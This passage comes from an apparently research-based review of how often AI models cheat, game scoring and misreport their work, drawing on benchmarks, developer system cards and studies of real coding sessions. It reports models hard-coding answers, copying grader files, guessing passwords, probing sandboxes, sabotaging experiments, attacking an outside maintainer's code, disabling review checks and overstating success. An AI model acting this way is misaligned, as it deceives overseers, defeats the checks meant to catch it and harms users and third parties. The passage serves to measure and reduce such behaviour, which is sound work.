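Nine problems is a very small sample, but the gap between 0.7% and 44% is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5's 44% is also far above its rate of around 0% on ImpossibleBench. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code an answer that is correct but not the expected one than a wrong one.

The definition of cheating affects the measured rate about as much as the choice of problems does. Claude Code wrote heuristics for 20.7% of the well-specified problems. Gabor and colleagues call these heuristics misaligned but do not count them as reward hacking, since a programmer who cannot solve a problem might reasonably offer a partial solution. Counting them would have made Claude Code's rate 22.8% instead of 2.1%.

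Thaman tested 13 models on longer jobs such as cleaning data, investigating server logs and making programs faster. Every task could be completed honestly, but shortcuts were also available. In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two. It listed the files in its workspace and copied the answers from one that belonged to the grader. The answer was correct, so the run would have passed a test that checked only accuracy.

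The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. Each model's rate comes from roughly 275 scored results, so a model with an observed rate of 0% could still have a true rate as high as about 1.3%.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 have the same architecture and the same initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases (confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Thaman considers this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more cheating, but concedes that the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

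The overall gap is convincing, but the breakdown by task type is puzzling. Each type has only about 60 to 70 results per model, so a single case of cheating would give a rate of about 1.5%. The published rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8% for every type, which simple counts could not produce.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, where each task needs the previous one's output. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Some increase is inevitable, since longer chains offer more chances to cheat. If an agent cheated on 1.5% of tasks regardless of chain length, about 7% of five-task chains would contain cheating, close to the observed average of 8.1%. But a constant rate would produce a steady rise, without the jump or the levelling off. Thaman points out that the fifth task is the first that the grader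 scores on hidden data, so the agent can no longer check its own work. This is a plausible explanation for the jump, but with five chains per model at each length, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

These benchmarks are mostly programming tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which involve no code. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link to rate the conversation, but it can raise its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. Every model they tested cheated at a noticeable rate in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate of cheating, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

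Averages over these eight settings are hard to interpret as failure rates because the settings don't all measure the same thing. For the sales agent, the rate is the share of runs in which it cheats. For the customer service agent, it is the difference between how often the agent withholds the link from angry customers and from friendly ones, so an agent that withheld it from everyone would score zero.

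Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models, each with one version from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. In every pair, the later version cheated more, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier versions could not get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat.

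Cheating rose by 56% from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 in the eight settings, which supports Thaman's conclusion about the direction of the effect. The size of the effect remains unclear, because Thaman found a 23-fold difference between V3 and R1-Zero.

### Developers' own figures

Developers can measure cheating during training, which outsiders rarely see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports how often models were rewarded for cheating in training. An older Claude model screened training episodes for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, then judged whether each attempt had earned a reward. In a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models,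 from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.

Attempts to cheat were far more common than rewarded cheating. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. The rates for attempted and rewarded cheating come from somewhat different sets of environments, but they suggest that Mythos 5.1 tried to cheat hundreds of times for each time it was rewarded for it.

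The rate of rewarded cheating matters for training, but the rate of attempts matters more for a safety case. An attempt may fail in training because the developer has locked the relevant file, but the system where the agent is later deployed may not lock it. At the invented water plant, nothing prevented the agent from changing the alarm threshold. However, Anthropic warns that whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context, so the 20% figure probably includes some harmless searching.

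Anthropic also screened for episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of environments, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.18%, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6. The screening classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. In a separate test, the coding environment contained leaked answers. Mythos 5.1 used them without telling the user at about the same rate as earlier models, and much less often than Claude Opus 5.

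The results were worse when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Early in training, Anthropic noticed that some tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, and that models could earn a reward by guessing common passwords. Anthropic then built an evaluation from environments that had not shown this problem in training. All the Claude models it tested tried to guess or find credentials in every episode, and Mythos 5.1 took more drastic measures in around 20% of them. In further tests on unfamiliar computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 reward hacked in other ways, such as searching for answer files, around 15% of the time.

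This is more direct evidence for METR's suggestion that models learn to cheat in training and then cheat elsewhere, because Anthropic saw cheating earn rewards during training and then found similar behaviour in new environments. Anthropic judged that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed them from future training runs, but too late to affect Mythos 5.1.

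Anthropic's automated behavioural tests may miss some of what models do when given impossible tasks. Anthropic has found that models sometimes look for holes in their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they run, when they cannot complete a task inside it. Its tests cover some such cases, but it believes many other scenarios need the same scrutiny. In those tests, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 tried to reach things outside the sandbox at similar rates, and Claude Mythos 5 did so considerably more often.

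OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concentrates on deception. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol's rate of failing to admit this was ten times Astra's. In a simulated research task set by the evaluation company Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100 (36%).

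To get a less artificial sample, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use and had both models redo the last step, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). It flagged milder problems, such as overstating success, in 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of Sol's. These flags cover much more than reward hacking, including the use of passwords without permission.

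The comparison is weaker because the monitor based its decisions on the models' written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The fall in flags could therefore be partly due to misbehaviour that was harder to see. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded those runs.

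### Why the rates differ so much

Among the rates in this table, the highest is more than 1,000 times the lowest.

| Reported by | Model and setting | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, coding environments in training | Rewarded cheating | About 0.06% |
| METR | o3, HCAST | Cheating found by a judge and human review | 0.7% |
| Gabor and colleagues | GPT-5 in Codex, well-specified problems | Hard-coded answers | 0.7% |
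| Thaman | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, standard tasks | Any exploit in the logs | 13.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, unfamiliar computer tasks | Reward hacking | About 15% |
| Gabor and colleagues | o3, RE-Bench | Cheating found by METR | 30.4% |
| Gabor and colleagues | GPT-5 in Codex, nine problems with faulty tests | Hard-coded answers | 44% |
| Rogero | Claude Opus 4.6, early MirrorCode | Attempts found by METR | About 80% |

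The same model can appear near both ends of the range of reported rates. GPT-5's cheating rate rose from 0.7% to 44% when the tests were faulty, and o3's rose from 0.7% to 30.4% when it could read the scoring code and other conditions also changed. A model therefore has no single cheating rate, and a figure means little without the task and the definition of cheating.

Models cheated more often when tasks were harder. Thaman made the same tasks more difficult by adding data and tightening time limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. An honest solution typically took 23 tool calls, up from 12. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rise for Sonnet 4.5 alone could be chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a rise in all 13 models. A manufacturer that found no cheating on easy cases could not assume there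 would be none on hard ones.

Some models cheat less when given an honest alternative. In one of the eight settings, the agent has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the agent to skip any task it could not do, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, for which it fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well for programming problems with a faulty test. Across these settings, OpenAI's and xAI's models cheated much less when given the option, while the other models cheated about as much as before or slightly more.

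An instruction's effect depends on how specific it is. METR added general requests to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. In the results Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. A prompt about real-world stakes also made no clear difference.

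Naming the forbidden action works better. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models which exploit to avoid in each setting, the exploit rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Cheating fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the programming settings.

The UK AI Security Institute saw a larger effect from instructions in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that in real use nobody knows every possible exploit in advance, so nobody can forbid them all.

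### Closing the loopholes

Evaluators can also harden the environment by removing opportunities to cheat. Thaman restricted the agent's access to files, protected the scoring code, verified each step and randomised intermediate results. Together these measures cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate only fell from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could do most of the work without cheating. Protecting the scoring code and rejecting badly formed output reduced cheating the most on its own, by 41.5%, followed by restricting file access, at 36.9%.

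This large gain came from ordinary engineering, without retraining any model. But Thaman expects diminishing returns, because more capable models may find loopholes that current ones miss. Anthropic had tested its computer-use environments for loopholes before training, but it had tested many of them with older models that could not find the loopholes Mythos 5.1 later used. Blocking one route can also lead an agent to another. If a developer removes access to the command line, a model may still run code through the web browser. Similarly, Rogero reports that the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that their agents tried other commands to get around the block.

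Developers could penalise cheating whenever a monitor detects it in training. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor cannot detect, and recommends using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring. Either approach may lower the measured rate of cheating, but only fixing the scoring removes the loopholes.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero reports that more capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, except for Claude models. A June 2026 study by the coding company Cursor found the same pattern, except among GPT models. Cursor used an auditor model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a popular programming benchmark. The auditor classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working it out. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it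 had evaluated with the same set-up.

More reasoning also seems to increase cheating slightly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six cheated more at high effort, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. But every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating.

By contrast, Rogero reports that more capable models cheated less on SpecBench, a May 2026 benchmark of long programming tasks. Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend over time across all developers, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. Developers' own comparisons also mostly show newer models cheating less than older ones, although developers choose which tests to publish.

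Thaman's results suggest that capability is not the main cause of cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but on the standard versions Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, while o3 cheated in 11.8% of cases. Greater ability gives a model more ways to cheat, but the difference in how often these two models did so most likely comes from their training.

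The claim that cheating methods have become more sophisticated is less disputed. The cheating that METR saw in o3 was mostly blatant. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answer key online. It found and decoded the answers in two runs and failed in sixteen others. In its intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed a task's secret tests.

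A falling cheating rate on a fixed benchmark can also be misleading, because models cheat less on easy tasks and the same tasks become easier as models improve. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that the decline they saw among Anthropic's models may mean only that cheating has moved to harder problems. To settle the question, evaluators would have to compare cheating rates on tasks chosen to be equally hard for each model.

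## Whether models cheat less when the stakes are high

Most published cheating rates come from programming tasks, where a faked result hurts nobody. A model might take more care in a hospital or a water plant, so the coding figures could overstate the risk there. It might also cheat just as often, because its training rewarded shortcuts whatever the subject. The evidence somewhat favours the view that models cheat just as often, although much of it comes from scenarios that a model could recognise as fiction.

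### Telling a model that the work matters

METR presented one of its programming tasks to o3 as a way to help scientists do research with real-world effects. The model planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with 16 of 20 under the original prompt. With so few attempts, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 37 percentage points to a rise of about 17. Mentioning the stakes therefore didn't come close to eliminating cheating, but it may have reduced it by a useful amount. METR adds that the examples were contrived in a way the model would probably notice, so o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

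People who did METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. A few people cheated more simply, by starting their clock late.

The context in a prompt can affect how often a model cheats. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small replication in which o3 cheated in all 10 attempts at one task. Clearer instructions did not help, but with a "more situational" instruction, o3 cheated in 3 out of 10 attempts.

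Other experiments raised the stakes for the model itself. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played puzzle games that contained planted opportunities to cheat. The prompts ranged from a plain instruction to win, through promises of rewards and punishments, to a threat to replace a losing model. Cheating rates barely changed overall, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under more pressure. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also found no effect from a shutdown threat among the three models that cheated, whose cheating rate was 67% with the threat and 68% without it. Repeated failure and criticism, however, raised the rate to 86%. That result comes from an unplanned exploratory analysis, but it is worrying for safety-critical work because an agent in an emergency may well fail several times while people criticize it.

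### From minor harm to serious harm

A model that learns to cheat when the harm is minor might still not cheat when the harm would be serious. To test this, researchers used a language model to write 8,993 short scenarios, then fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 750 of them. In the training scenarios, cheating caused only minor harm, such as someone getting caught in the rain because of a bad weather forecast.

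The researchers then tested the model on scenarios in which a high score required causing serious harm. In one, an agent flew a drone through a warehouse after a fire and earned a point for every hot spot it recorded. It could create more hot spots by setting fire to the stock. GPT-4.1 cheated successfully in 28% of the serious-harm scenarios before fine-tuning and in 78% afterwards.

The increase is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment made it easy for cheating to carry over from training to the test. The same process generated the training and test scenarios, so they were much more alike than a coding task and a task on a hospital ward. In every prompt, the researchers told the model that it was in training and how its score would be calculated, which drew attention to the loophole. They also trained the model to copy example answers, whereas developers mostly use reinforcement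 learning for this kind of task. Human reviewers found that 22 of 25 exploitable scenarios worked as intended. The result shows that learned cheating can carry over to harmful situations, but the 78% figure does not estimate how often this would happen in practice.

GPT-4.1 already cheated at a rate of 28% before it was trained on these scenarios. Among other models without the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated in more than half of the serious-harm scenarios, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 cheated in fewer than 10%.

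A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They trained models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never practised. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, reports that this happened in less than 1% of cases in new environments, but that further training against it did not eliminate it. The review describes the evidence on reward hacking as a consistent but weak signal, partly because the training was artificial.

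### Cheating that spreads to other misconduct

Learning to cheat may also make a model behave worse in ways unrelated to any score, which researchers call emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a later test. In that test, the model's scores for misaligned behaviour rose clearly once it began to cheat, but showed no such rise in training runs where it never learned to cheat.

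To a safety engineer, this looks like a possible common-cause failure. Suppose the operators of the invented water plant rely on the agent's reports to catch its shortcuts. If the training that taught the agent to raise the alarm threshold also made it less honest, the shortcut and the false report would tend to occur together.

One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer uses a prompt during training to tell the model that exploiting the scoring is acceptable in that setting. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to break rules. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with such prompts had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

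The researchers also tried to teach a model the same belief by training it on documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model stated the belief, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but this did not prevent the wider misalignment. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how training has changed it.

Models trained with inoculation prompting still learned to cheat. At the water plant, the agent might honestly report that it had raised the threshold, which would help, but the alarm would stay silent until somebody read the report. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also raises the concern that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it, so that it appears only when the context contains particular triggers. A test without those triggers would miss it.

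### Observed and hidden scores

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests models on a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. The agent moves around a grid and collects a score it can see, while a separate hidden score measures safety, meaning how well the agent does what the designers wanted. The prompt shows the grid and the possible moves but does not explain the goal or the hazards. Four models each played 100 episodes of every puzzle.

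In one puzzle, which closely resembles the water plant, the agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered, and it can alter its own view so that all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed score and 3.4 on the hidden one. Using the trick fully would have earned about 55, so the model seems to have used it only a little.

Some of the other results look less like cheating. In a puzzle with a supervisor who is sometimes absent, all four models took a shortcut through a hazardous area, and GPT-5-mini had an observed score of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. But the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not taking advantage of the absence. They may not have understood the hazard.

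In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect points. This was bad play rather than an exploit, as Çağatan and Zhao call it, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed proper laps and got both a higher observed score (24.1 against 9.4) and a higher hidden one.

The same Qwen model also achieved a high safety score by mistake. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, the model walked straight onto the square that interrupts it because it mistook the square for an object to collect. A different symbol on the square might have changed the result, but a safety assessor who saw only the score would have concluded that the model accepts shutdown.

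Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the observed score. The observed score rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Larger models of up to 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The prompt did not mention harm, so these experiments cannot show whether a model would cheat less if told that someone could get hurt.

### Plants and clinics

Few researchers have tested for reward hacking in simulated plants or clinics, and some of the available examples come from studies of other questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned to add rare diseases to every case to earn points. The automatic grader also gave higher scores to vague diagnoses that matched many diseases. The medical subject matter alone did not discourage either shortcut, and the developers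 added a penalty for both. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audit agents that build clinical prediction models. They look for another kind of cheating, in which a prediction uses information that would not yet exist when a doctor needed it.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target in each of 40 scenarios. In one scenario, a script admits patients whose lab result is 10.0 or lower, and an agent decided to "correct" the patients' records. Models often judged their own conduct unethical when asked to review it afterwards.

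*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent that made false reports even while controlling the temperature in a working industrial plant, through a separate safety layer. There was no sign that it was trying to raise a score. For 3 hours and 10 minutes it issued no command, yet it reported five changes to the setting and gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. Twice it saw that the setting had not moved, and both times it blamed the plant.

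### Whether credible harm makes a difference

A more optimistic reading is that models cheat in these scenarios because they can tell the harm is fictional. METR considered o3's cheating fairly benign because the faults were easy to notice, and thought situations in which the cheating would cause substantial harm were rather contrived.

Scenario designers also look for failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn that they deliberately searched for bad behaviour and tailored details to the models they were testing. In one simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs. One other model acted covertly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. Gemini also remarked most often that the scenario might be a test, but it sabotaged the experiment about as often when it said so (7 of 12 runs) as when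 it did not (4 of 8).

Models that recognise a test can respond in opposite ways. In the serious-harm scenarios described earlier, the researchers read 15 samples of written reasoning from each of two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the scenario as an alignment test in 10 of its samples and tended to stress ethics. Gemini 3 Pro identified it as one in 8 and often argued that simulated harm did not matter. *CheatBench* (2026) reports that agents still cheat when they suspect that their honesty is being tested.

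An incident in July 2026 is better evidence because the people at risk were real. The UK AI Security Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and it described the maintainer as simulated.

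Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether better evidence would have stopped the model's attack. They resumed the task just before the attack, this time with simulated tools, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. With about four additions, the model usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

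Evidence of harm had no measurable effect on the attack, but a direct prohibition prevented it in most runs. This agrees with the earlier finding that naming a forbidden exploit works better than a general appeal. At the water plant, a rule against changing the threshold would probably do more than a warning that an overflow could injure someone. Even with the prohibition, the failure rate of 3 in 25 is slightly worse than the one in ten that HSE assumes for a human operator.

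The experiment covers one cybersecurity scenario and an attack outside the permitted scope, which is not quite the same as gaming a score, but it exposes a weakness in the optimistic reading. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked the models whether the maintainer was real, all the clearly invalid arguments they found in the answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, which produced the most such arguments. Anthropic found a similar bias in its own incidents, where Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. If a model tends to conclude that harm is fictional whenever that lets it finish the task, real danger will deter it only to a limited extent.

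Newer Claude models made far fewer attempts to cause harm in a further set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had a rate of 0%, but it mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for holding back, rather than harm or the limits of its task, and it might well have gone further if the attack had been easier.

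## Cheating and false reports in everyday use

Records of ordinary work avoid some of the problems with tests, because no evaluator chose the tasks and the model had fewer signs that it was being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own earlier work as real use or evaluation. It classified about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of standard tests.

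In everyday use, researchers have to judge from the transcript of a stranger's session whether the agent cheated, whereas a benchmark designer knows which file holds the answers. Everyday tasks also rarely have a score to exploit, so researchers count related conduct, such as disabling a check or reporting unfinished work as finished. They find these cases with a monitor, which is a model or program that reads the records and flags failures.

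### Disabled checks and false claims of success

In August 2026, the research lab Transluce published a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, some from its own use of coding agents and the rest from SWE-chat, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions. Transluce looked for "overselling" and "monitor evasion". Overselling means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the transcript supports. Monitor evasion means weakening or bypassing a check on the agent's own work without the user's informed permission, for example by deleting a failing test or skipping a required review.

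Claude Opus 5 judged every transcript against a written rubric for each behaviour. Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from a description of the behaviour and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers revised the drafts by hand. They tried each rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had marked as severe, compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled themselves, and rewrote the rubric. After several rounds, they added a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the severe cases. For each one, it made the best argument that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether the verdict should stand.

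A case was severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. Flagrant conduct included inventing test results and disabling a check because it would have blocked the work. Serious consequences included deploying unreviewed code to production and destroying data. The judge could not call an honest mistake severe, and had to give the agent the benefit of the doubt when the transcript was unclear. A later apology or correction did not clear the agent.

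In one severe case, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool, and every reply came back blank. The agent made up all the answers and saved them as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would rely on. In another, a project required a review before anyone could change the main version of its code. The agent removed the requirement, added its changes and then restored the requirement. This resembles the raised alarm threshold at the invented water plant, except that anyone who checked the settings afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

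Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. A session can contain both, so the share with at least one is between 1.9% and 3.7%.

The 1.9% rate is less precise than expected for a sample this large, because one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases. It corresponds to roughly 110 of the 6,000 sessions in *SWE-chat*, and perhaps 50 of those came from that user. Transluce suggests this is because the user had written explicit rules for code review, whereas many coding sessions have no checks to evade. If so, the rate among sessions with checks is higher than 1.9%, and that rate is more relevant to a hospital or a power plant.

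Another reason the true rates are probably higher is that the judge may have missed severe cases. The researchers focused on removing false alarms, and the second model reviewed only cases the judge had already marked as severe, so the study doesn't estimate how many the judge missed. Transluce says lies by omission were particularly hard to catch. The study may also have counted some cases it shouldn't have, because a few users seemed content with the shortcuts. One kept giving work to an agent that had repeatedly overridden the protection on the main code.

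Transluce reports results for each model but warns against using them to compare models. Developers use different models for different work, so each model's sessions are not a random sample of the data. A model that people trust with large, closely reviewed projects would have more checks to evade. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give every model the same tasks, as OpenAI did when it replayed its staff's coding work with two models.

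Although naming a forbidden action was found to work better than a general appeal, agents in the transcripts often broke explicit written rules, reasoning that a change was small or that skipping the check was "pragmatic". In one session, an automatic block stopped an agent from editing code it was supposed to delegate to others, and the agent deleted the trigger for the block.

### Failures that developers noticed

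*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted a failure only if the developer objected to it or corrected it in the conversation. The study analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so its results are not fully independent of Transluce's.

GPT-5.4 first picked out 29,896 possible breakdowns between developer and agent. A second pass rejected almost half of them, usually because the developer had not complained or because the claim depended on something missing from the log. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions to look for missed breakdowns, and rated coverage at 1.77 out of 2.

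Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the breakdowns. For instance, an agent might say that an upload had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that it had not. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common.

The percentage is a share of breakdowns, so it is not a failure rate. Dividing the roughly 3,640 inaccurate reports by the number of sessions gives about 18 per 100 sessions, ten times Transluce's 1.8%. Much of the gap arises because Tang and colleagues included honest mistakes and trivial errors, and counted each inaccurate report separately, even when several came from one session.

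This method cannot detect false reports that the developer believed, which are the ones that would matter most in safety-critical work. Operators at the water plant who trusted the falling alarm count, for example, would not have complained about it.

Most of the breakdowns did little harm. In 90.5% of them, the developer lost only time and trust, and in 8.4% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven breakdowns (0.07%), about one for every 1,900 sessions, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent's changes to a cloud service destroyed user data. The count of eleven is uncertain because the model that graded severity agreed with the experts' labels only 64% of the time. When the researchers repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with a second model, they reported only that the share stayed below 2%.

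Tang and colleagues report that 91% of the visible repairs came only after the developer pushed back, and they doubt that people can keep supervising agents this closely as the jobs they delegate get longer. The concern is reasonable, but the 91% is partly a result of the method, which would usually have left out failures that an agent corrected before anyone complained.

Breakdowns also tended to recur within a project. After a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Systematic failures would produce this pattern if their triggers stayed in the project, but so would developers who complain often. Over time, breakdowns per user message fell while inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them, so it is unclear whether inaccurate reports became more or less frequent.

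### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own traffic

Developers can monitor far more traffic than outside researchers can. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used GPT-5 to grade individual ChatGPT replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so it mostly covers chat. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

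| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in about 0.26% of replies. In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers class this behavior as reward hacking.

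The study aimed to predict such rates before a model's release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 281 misrepresentations of completed work per 100,000 replies, close to the actual 259. But it predicted only 1.7 cases of calculator hacking, and the actual rate was 21 times higher. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including differences in their tools. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue, although they usually did better where the rate had changed by half or more.

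Rates also varied during a single model's deployment, and the typical variation was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, though OpenAI was changing system prompts during this time. A manufacturer could not assume that a rate measured once would hold for the life of the product.

Anthropic reports a much lower figure for Claude Mythos 5.1, from monitoring internal use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. Launching such agents was the rarer behaviour. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

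### Rates per completion and per session

A completion is one output from a model, and an agent typically produces a new one at every step. The sessions in *SWE-chat* contain 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If each call takes one completion, the agent has about 59 chances to misbehave in an average session. If each completion independently has a probability p of misbehaviour, the probability of at least one case in a session of n completions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

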